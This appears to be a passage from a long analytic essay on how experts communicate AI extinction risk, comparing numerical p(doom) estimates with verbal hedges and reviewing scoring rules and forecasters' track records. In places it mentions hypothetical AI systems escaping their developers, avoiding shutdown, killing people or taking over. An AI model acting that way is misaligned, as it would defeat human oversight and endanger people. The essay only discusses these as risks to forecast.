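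He then gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 and asks readers to treat it the same way. But that number doesn't clearly have the same properties. Good forecasters don't converge on it, since the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended at 20% and 0.12%. Nobody has a record of calibration on extinctions. The estimate may change sensibly with news, but people disagree about which news should change it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that judgement can produce good probabilities for unique events, as the Samotsvety example shows, but the example doesn't show that judgement has produced a good probability of extinction from AI.

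Another common complaint is that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander answers that a probability is the result of reasoning, whether the reasoning took hundreds of hours or two seconds. He compares quoting Bengio's 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Listeners learn from the figure that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing, and they can read those arguments, though the figure is not itself an argument.

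The comparison with climatologists works for the claim that Bengio is worried, but less well for the 20% figure. Climatologists largely agree that the planet is warming, and readers of their papers can see how the data lead to that conclusion. Bengio's published arguments explain why AI might be dangerous, but they would fit an estimate of 5% or 40% about equally well. AI experts also disagree so much that a reader can't defer to one without ignoring another.

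### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

A single credence doesn't show how much its holder knows, as Keynes saw, and Alexander thinks it doesn't have to. He imagines three coins. One is fair. Another is biased, but nobody knows towards which side. The third might be a coin, a roulette wheel or an election, and someone has arbitrarily called one set of outcomes heads and the rest tails. The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases.

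Ordinary language also doesn't show how much evidence supports an answer. Alexander says he would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, though dozens of good studies support the first answer and only common sense supports the second. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

He goes too far when he adds that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. We could ask her separately whether AI will destroy the world in the coming century, whether something else will, and whether the world will survive. If ignorance always means 50%, she gives 50% each time. But exactly one of these things will happen, so her answers should add up to 100%, not 150%. If she treats the three possibilities as equally likely instead, AI gets 33%, and splitting "something else" into nuclear war, pandemics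 and asteroids would lower that to 20%. Her answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, and because she knows nothing about them, she has no reason to prefer one division to another.

The third coin avoids this problem because its labels are arbitrary. A person who doesn't know which outcomes count as heads has no reason to favour heads over tails, since swapping the names would change nothing she knows. The labels "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are not arbitrary, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

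Alexander doesn't rely on the 50% himself. He says people object to it because they know quite a lot, for example that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. He also thinks AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Most people would agree with both points, but they could still estimate the risk from AI at 0.1% or at 20%.

### Likelihood and confidence

In the spring of 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA's search team said 95% and the agency's deputy director said 60%. Most people said about 80%, but a group whose job was to argue against the evidence said 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and settled on 50–50.

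Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers confused likelihood, which is the chance that a claim is true, with confidence, which is how good a basis someone has for judging that chance. They recommend combining estimates of likelihood into a single number, with more weight on the more credible ones. A simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's 50%. In a 2014 interview with WUSF, Friedman said that by choosing 50–50 the president had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

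Friedman and Zeckhauser use an example with two urns. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80% are. Someone who draws from one without knowing which has a 60% chance of drawing red (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80%). They conclude from this example that a range always implies a single number, even if the speaker never states it. People who defend imprecise probabilities would disagree, since they think a belief can really be a range.

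Friedman and Zeckhauser say that without other information, people should treat a range as its midpoint. This causes more difficulty for AI than for the urns. It is fairly harmless for 40% to 80%, but Scott Aaronson's range for AI catastrophe is 5% to 50%. The midpoint of that range is 27.5% counting in percentage points, or about 16% counting in multiples, since 16 is about three times 5 and 50 is about three times 16. For a range from 0.01% to 50%, the two midpoints are about 25% and 0.7%. As with Alexander's 50%, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A speaker with a wide range therefore has to say which parts she finds more plausible, because listeners can't work that out from the range.

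Confidence can also mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), separate the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far an estimate might move with new information. They asked 223 national security professionals, most of them American officers, about decisions such as whether to raid a compound that might hold hostages. The stated chance that the hostages were there was 60% or 75%, and the descriptions of confidence varied at random. All three kinds of confidence affected the answers. Telling the participants that the estimate could change substantially affected their wish to gather more information about twice as much as it affected any of their other judgements.

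Narayanan and Kapoor cite this framework and say that AI forecasts do badly on evidence and on the range of reasonable opinion, but they leave out how far the forecasts might move. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) argues that speakers should include this. The less a credence would move in response to new evidence, the more resilient it is. Lewis argues that someone whose best guess is 0.37 should say 0.37 and add that another hour's thought might double or halve it. Blurring the number to "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" would, in Lewis's view, throw information away.

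A resilient estimate isn't necessarily a good one, however. A p(doom) can stay the same because its owner has studied the question thoroughly, or because no evidence that could change it will arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the second, since they think little evidence could move anyone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example in the documentation for its 2023 study. Eve has a p(doom) of 3% and thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If her p(doom) would be 3% whether or not the attack happened, finding out would give her no evidence about doom. Her estimate is resilient to that event, but this is no reason to trust it more.

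### Two people who say 10%

Suppose Anna and Ben both say that there is about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade. Anna is sure that 10% is the right figure. Ben is torn evenly between two pictures of the future. In one, AI is an ordinary technology and the risk is 0.1%. In the other, AI is very hard to control and the risk is 20%. His overall credence is:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%

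Suppose a precaution that costs 5 units would completely remove the danger of a catastrophe that would cost 100. Without the precaution, both expect to lose about 10 units, so both should pay the 5, and the difference between them doesn't matter for this single choice.

It does matter if they can do research first. Suppose Ben could learn from a study which of his pictures is right. If the risk is 20%, he takes the precaution and loses 5 units. If it is 0.1%, he skips it and expects to lose only 0.1. His expected loss with the study is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.55 units, compared with 5 without it, so he should be willing to pay up to 2.45 units for the study. Anna should pay nothing, because she doesn't expect the study to change her mind.

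They would also disagree about the risk over a century, even though they have the same p(doom) for ten years. If the risk stays the same in every decade and nobody takes precautions, Anna thinks humanity has a 35% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe (0.9¹⁰). Ben thinks it has about a 55% chance, because in his safer picture humanity almost certainly avoids one (0.5 × 0.999¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰).

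Ben's 10% also doesn't match the risk in either of his pictures. If he gave the safer picture a 60% chance, his average would fall only to about 8%, but the figure he thought most likely to be right would be 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about forecasters with widely spread beliefs. Scoring rules reward these forecasters for reporting the average, while what people ordinarily mean by a "true belief" may be closer to the median. The average is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for the precaution, but someone who hears only "8%" can't tell that Ben thinks the danger is probably tiny.

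### What to add to a number

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered. This request and the work on confidence suggest what a careful speaker could say. She could put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at about 10%, and explain that this is a judgement and not the output of a model. Like Ben, she could describe the pictures she is torn between and the weight she gives each. She could then name something that would change her estimate. For instance, it would rise to 16% if an AI system escaped its developers and avoided being shut down for a month before 2030, and fall to 8% otherwise.

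Listeners can check those last two figures against the speaker's 10% estimate. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, a person's current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later. The speaker's figures are consistent if she thinks the escape has a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%. If she had said her estimate would rise whether or not the escape happened, her current estimate would be too low.

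Her wording could also help. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* reports experiments in which sentences about confidence led people to think about what someone knows, while sentences about likelihood led them to think about chance and frequencies. "There is a 10% chance" may therefore sound more like a measurement than "my own estimate is 10%".

A speaker who added all this would have a good answer to the charge of false precision, because nobody could reasonably mistake her 10% for a measurement. Critics could also dispute specific parts of her reasoning, such as the picture in which the risk is 20% or the weight she gives it. But she still wouldn't have a reference class or a theory, and someone who rejects both of her pictures has no reason to accept an average of them.

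## How are numbers and hedges misunderstood?

Listeners may misunderstand a speaker's 10% even when she gives reasons and a range, and they may also misunderstand hedges such as "unlikely" and "possible". Psychologists have measured both kinds of misunderstanding, mostly by asking members of the public to read forecasts about the climate, floods and volcanoes. None of the experiments in this section concerned AI or compared the safety community with academic researchers, so applying their results to p(doom) takes some guesswork.

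### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, so they had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an invasion was likely.

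Kent and a colleague made a chart that matched phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. They cut the chart from eleven levels to five because the evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

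Kent kept "possible" off the scale and wanted analysts to use it, without any adjective, only for important events whose chances they couldn't estimate. An academic who calls an AI catastrophe "possible" may likewise mean that they can't estimate its chances. But Kent admitted that people also use "possible" for a low probability, below 20, 30 or 40%, so a listener can hear an estimate when the speaker is declining to give one. Kent also noticed that analysts used "could" both for what might happen and for what a country was able to do. Headlines about Evan Hubinger's post had the same ambiguity.

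Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the chart. Kent disparagingly called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians". One of them said he was giving language a "bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and won't notice how carefully a writer has chosen between "probable" and "almost certain". Kent agreed, and said he deplored it.

### How readers interpret official terms

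Later experiments support the poets on that point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability terms numerical meanings, much as Kent wanted to. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also click to open the panel's table of meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

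| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the volunteers' median reading was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers generally took extreme terms to be less extreme than intended, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones.

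Access to the official table hardly helped. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each term could cover, and 13% of these ranges fell entirely within the official one without the table, compared with 19% with it. These results suggest that the chart Kent thought of printing at the back of every intelligence estimate would have done little good.

Some of the sentences were hard to follow. The team had rewritten four of them to balance the terms, which produced double negatives such as a claim that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. But readers gave similar answers to all the sentences with the same term, so the double negatives probably weren't the main problem.

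Budescu later led a much larger study in which over 11,000 people in 24 countries read the sentences in 17 languages. Fordham University reported that most of them took "very likely" to mean around 70%. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the terms as the panel intended, and 40% did when they also saw numbers.

These results suggest that hedges don't always play a danger down. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 2% may lead readers to think of a much higher figure. But the volunteers were reading about climate change, which most people already accept as real. A reader who thinks human extinction from AI is science fiction might take "very unlikely" to mean zero.

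The vagueness of the word "doom" may add to the confusion. Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about the vague "most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not be the cause. Still, the team's advice to define an event precisely before attaching a probability to it applies well to p(doom).

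### Two phrases with the same odds

Two hedges can suggest about the same probability and still leave very different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), reported eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average they took the phrases to mean 24% and 19%. Their other answers differed much more:

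| What readers did | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Picked, as an example, a sea-level rise that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

The bottom row shows the strangest result. Readers had just said that "unlikely" means a probability of about 24%, but as an example of something unlikely they chose an outcome that had not occurred in any of the models. Many of them seem to take the word to mean "practically impossible", even though they give it a substantial probability when asked for a number.

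In another experiment, people who read newspaper headlines also thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" had weaker evidence than one who called it "a small possibility". When the forecast was for less rain, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The team also tested a numerical range with 802 people, who read a forecast about global warming. "A 10–33% probability" and "a small probability" led them to focus on the warming happening, while "unlikely" led them to focus on it not happening. This may explain part of the disagreement about AI. A researcher who calls a catastrophe unlikely and one who puts it at 10% could hold the same belief, yet listeners may think that the first is dismissing the danger and the second is warning about it.

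The wording affected worry less consistently. The 802 readers reported about the same concern whichever version they saw, but in a later experiment the positive wording made people more concerned about a rise in temperature. The number may therefore make people think more about a catastrophe without frightening them much more than the word would.

### When the unlikely happens

Forecasters also lose more credibility when an unlikely event occurs if they expressed its probability in words rather than numbers. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read about an erupting volcano. An expert said either that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or both, in either order. The participants rated how much they trusted the expert and how knowledgeable the expert seemed, then did so again after learning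 that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

The expert lost credibility in every version, most after saying only "unlikely" and least after saying only "20%". Adding the number after the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", still led to a significantly larger loss than giving the number alone. In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts about floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility as well as 20% did.

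Jenkins and colleagues think the word did badly because it made people picture the event not happening. The wording affected only participants' opinions of the expert. It made no significant difference to whether they would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for home insurance.

People would reassess forecasters after an AI disaster short of human extinction, such as an AI system escaping its developers and killing hundreds. The volcano experiment suggests that a professor who had called such a disaster unlikely would lose more trust than a forecaster who had given it a 20% chance, even if both had meant the same thing. The three experiments didn't include the more common case, in which someone warns of a 20% danger and nothing happens.

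Some scientists fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others read the same figure with either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions of the experiment covered tigers in India and global temperatures.

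Across the three topics, people rated their trust in the number at 4.5 out of 7 when they saw no uncertainty, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the verbal warning. They rated their trust in the report's writers at about 4.6 both without uncertainty and with a range, and about 4.2 with the warning. In the team's experiment on the live BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on 1,531 readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians.

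AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, from the group that surveys AI researchers, concludes that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair reading for official statistics, but P(doom) is a harder case. The experiments concerned measured facts about the present, and the unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. Readers might well react differently to Scott Aaronson's range of 5% to 50% for AI catastrophe, which is a tenfold spread for something that has never happened.

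### What listeners made of the 10%

Hubinger introduced his ">10%" with "I personally think", which usually marks an opinion. Shendruk wrote that the figure still "sounds scientific", as though he knew something others didn't. She objected that it isn't a statistic, but Hubinger never claimed it was.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people react this way because most probabilities they meet come from some reliable method, so they assume that any probability does, and trust a number more than a description. The van der Bles results fit this idea, since people trusted a figure with a range more than one with a verbal warning. But a range also shows how large the uncertainty is, while "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust numbers merely because they are numbers.

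Other people made the figure vaguer. Scribner wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. One in a billion is also a non-zero chance, so the phrase leaves out the most important part of what Hubinger said. Shendruk's table of well-known people's estimates lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at ">0%", which is a hedge written as a number. Kent pointed out that statisticians sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability", and ">0%" is no more informative than "possible".

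Lina Khan called herself an optimist when she gave a figure of 15%, which can sound pessimistic to someone new to the subject. It is close to the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette, which is one in six (about 17%). Her figure is optimistic compared with the 50% or 90% that some others give, and she was presumably making that comparison. An outsider would compare it with the risks of flying or taking a medicine.

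But numbers can also be less alarming than words. Jenkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Peters and others in which people were more willing to take a drug when they saw the chances of side effects, all 14% or lower, as numbers rather than words. In another, by Doyle and others, more people recommended evacuating from a volcano when they saw ranges such as 73–83% than when they saw words. These results are consistent with the idea that a number calms people if it's lower than the words had led them to expect, and alarms them if it's higher. A 10% chance that AI will kill everyone would shock someone who had never considered the possibility, but it might relieve someone who had just read "AI could kill us all".

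### "There is no strong evidence"

A hedge can mislead people as badly as a number can. A researcher who says there is no strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe may mean that nobody knows enough to judge, but listeners may conclude that scientists have looked into the danger and found it small.

Sometimes that conclusion would be right. It depends on whether anyone would have found evidence if the danger were real. Suppose a researcher starts with a 10% credence that a new AI system is dangerous. She runs tests that catch 90% of dangerous systems and never raise a false alarm, and they find nothing. By the standard rule for updating probabilities:

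P(dangerous | tests find nothing) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

If the tests catch only 10% of dangerous systems, the result is very different:

P(dangerous | tests find nothing) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1%

In both cases she can truthfully report that she found no evidence of danger, but her credence falls by almost nine tenths with the good tests and barely moves with the poor ones. Many people who worry about AI think that tests of current models are poor tests of systems that don't exist yet. According to Scribner, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Readers who overlook "today's" could easily take this as reassurance about the next decade.

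### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano published a detailed list of percentages in 2023, but in September 2026 he described the risk in words. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that "most people could die". The headline called this a warning of human extinction, although neither quotation mentions extinction. Christiano's 2023 list had given separate probabilities for an AI takeover and for the deaths of most people.

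In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Without percentages, his listeners couldn't tell whether the change from "meaningful" to "high" meant that he had become more worried in those two months or only that he had chosen a stronger word.

"High" might also mean more likely than not, or too high to accept, which could be as low as 5%. His earlier figures don't show which he meant. In 2023 he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without a three-year limit. If "high" means around 20%, he has become much more worried, because he now expects about the same risk within three years. If it means 5%, his overall estimate may not have changed.

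Christiano clearly doesn't object to stating probabilities, so his use of words instead of a number isn't a sign that he thinks the risk can't be given a probability. He may have thought a general audience would find words easier to follow, though this is a guess. Isaac King advises campaigners to use words for that reason.

The table below lists some typical statements and ways people could misunderstand them. Only the reading of "unlikely" is close to what the experiments measured. The others are plausible readings based on cases such as Khan's and Christiano's.

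| Statement | What the speaker may mean | What a listener may hear |
|---|---|---|
| "My p(doom) is 10%" | A rough personal belief, perhaps between 5% and 20% | A scientific measurement, or a prediction of disaster |
| "I'm an optimist, so 15%" | Less worried than others who answer this question | The danger is small, or the speaker is reckless |
| "A catastrophe is unlikely" | Perhaps 10% or 20%, so worth preparing for | It won't happen, and people who worry are wrong |
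| "There is no strong evidence" | Nobody can judge yet | Scientists have checked and the risk is small |
| "There is a high risk" | More than anyone should accept | More likely than not |
| "I can't give a number" | The evidence doesn't support one | The speaker isn't worried, or is hiding something |

### Loyalty and reputation

People also disagree about why others speak as they do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that claiming a high p(doom) "seems to have become a way to signal one's identity and commitment" within the safety community. King makes the same complaint and mentions a Twitter joke that people with a low p(doom) could now be refused a place in the effective altruists' "cuddle pile", but couldn't find the post again.

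Neither essay contains data on signalling, and the high numbers don't prove it. Self-selection would produce high numbers even if no one in the community cared what the others thought. A better test would randomly assign members to give their p(doom) either anonymously or in front of colleagues. Higher answers in front of colleagues would be good evidence of signalling.

The opposite accusation is that academics hedge to protect their reputations. Kent said something similar about intelligence analysts, himself included. In difficult cases, he wrote, they look for a phrase, such as "serious possibility", that seems to have a definite meaning but frees them from responsibility for the estimate.

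David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of Krueger's time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. This is better evidence than a critic's guess about other people's motives, because Krueger was there. But it is one person's account, and it explains silence better than hedging, since a researcher who is afraid to mention extinction would avoid the subject rather than say that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

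Academics may also prefer words simply because people generally do. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Erev and Cohen, who found that people like to receive probabilities as numbers but prefer to give them in words. The volcano experiment suggests that "unlikely" is a poor hedge for anyone trying to protect a reputation. "Possible" should be safer, since no outcome can prove it wrong, but the team didn't test it.

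People who give numbers can be under pressure as well. Kent complained that analysts weren't allowed to write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, officials asked what they were being paid for, or threatened to go to someone who knew less. Reporters who ask AI researchers for a p(doom) put them in a similar position, and some researchers may give a number mainly to be polite.

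Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The analysts wrote a warning that the figures rested on assumptions. They worried that someone would separate the tables from the warning, so they also printed a red notice across the tables forbidding their use without it. A p(doom) carries no such notice, so anyone who copies Hinton's 10–20% into a list can leave out that he calls it a wild guess.

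## Can forecasters be scored on events that may never happen?

Evan Hubinger's forecast has a deadline of September 2036. If he had written only that AI "could" kill everyone, no outcome would have counted against him. People can record a percentage with a deadline in a public log and grade it when the deadline passes. Defenders of p(doom) often argue that giving numbers therefore makes forecasters accountable in a way that hedging doesn't.

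Extinction is an awkward case for this argument because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. If people are alive to check in 2036, Hubinger's 10% will score slightly worse than a forecast of 0%, though this will prove little, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Since the lowest forecast does best whenever anyone is alive to score it, a forecaster who cared only about her score would say 0% whatever she believed.

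A forecaster who can't be scored on extinction may still have a record on other questions, such as next year's test scores for AI models, and readers might use that record to judge how far to trust her on extinction.

### Two ways to grade a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

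Suppose Maya and Tom forecast five events for the coming year. Maya stays near the middle and Tom is bold.

| Event | Maya | Tom | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wins a programming championship | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| A large country bans open models | 40% | 5% | No |
| A leading AI company goes bankrupt | 40% | 5% | No |
| An AI agent hacks a real company during a test | 40% | 2% | Yes |
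| Average Brier score | 0.200 | 0.194 | |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.592 | 0.823 | |

Tom narrowly wins on the Brier score despite his bad miss on the hacking, because the penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1. His logarithmic penalty for that miss is 3.91, more than Maya's total for all five questions. If he had said 0%, his average Brier score would have risen only to 0.202, but his logarithmic score would have been infinite, and no later success could have lowered it. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" that AI ends the world by 2030 also risks an infinite logarithmic score, at least in theory.

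Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her true credence. If her credence is p and she reports q, her expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, so she does best by making q equal to p. With a credence of 10%, she expects a penalty of 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.13 if she reports 30%. The gap between forecast and outcome has to be squared. If the penalty were the gap itself, she would expect 0.18 for honestly reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting 0%.

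Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the infinite penalty pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range. But, as they note, a proper scoring rule rewards forecasting the average of that range, so a higher forecast worsens the expected score.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the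 current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which such formulas predict well.

On AI, the participants expected much less than they got.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
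| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. These four rows are an unfair sample because all four events happened, which favors forecasters who tend to give high probabilities. The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was about 0.01 million.

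The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the institute could not use accuracy, as it had hoped to, to decide whose estimates of existential risk to believe. Nor can anyone use these results to dismiss either the AI experts' 3% for extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The test was fairly weak because it had few questions, spread over several subjects, and the groups differed little in accuracy. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

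A survey of 421 forecasters at the start of 2025 gives some evidence that people who fear AI do not exaggerate what it will do next. Three quarters of them put the chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction above 10%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Their one clear exaggeration was about public opinion, as they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem and about 0.6% did. Those who expected machines able to do every job by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

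Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, graded forecasts over a longer period, 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

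Todd included his own wrong forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given a 7% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for such a solution.

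Todd chose which forecasts to grade, and some of his own earlier ones were loose enough that he had to judge whether they were "on track". Still, the errors are too large and consistent for this to explain them. Their implications for a person's p(doom) depend on the reasons behind it. People who gave a low figure because they thought powerful AI was decades away have lost much of their reason for it, but the errors don't show whether engineers will keep AI under control, since none of the questions tested that.

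### A forecast that changed in three months

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is an example of public accountability when a forecast goes wrong. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence. They found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and included many figures that readers could check. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

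After the first year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Some grades required a choice even when the figures were exact. For example, the length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the group's intended projection, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

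The group also revised its forecasts in public. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

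Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company in 2027 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They looked for the flaw in their model and listed some candidates, but reached no firm conclusion.

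A forecast of 4% for something that happens scores 3.2 on the logarithmic score, nearly as bad as Tom's miss. But it is less certain that this event happened than that an Olympiad medal was won. The 1.7 is an estimate based on METR's estimate, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the group has been open, readers can see exactly what it believed in August and how wrong it thinks it was, but they can't tell from this whether the November forecast is better.

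### What record do academics have?

Few academics who decline to give a p(doom) keep a graded record of their predictions. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, is an exception among the sceptics. He published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He plans to continue until 2050, when he will be 95.

In the summer of 2026, Brooks scored seven more of his 2018 predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He had also predicted that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028, and he marked this correct a year and a half early because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one kind. He admits he was sometimes too optimistic, as when he expected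 weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

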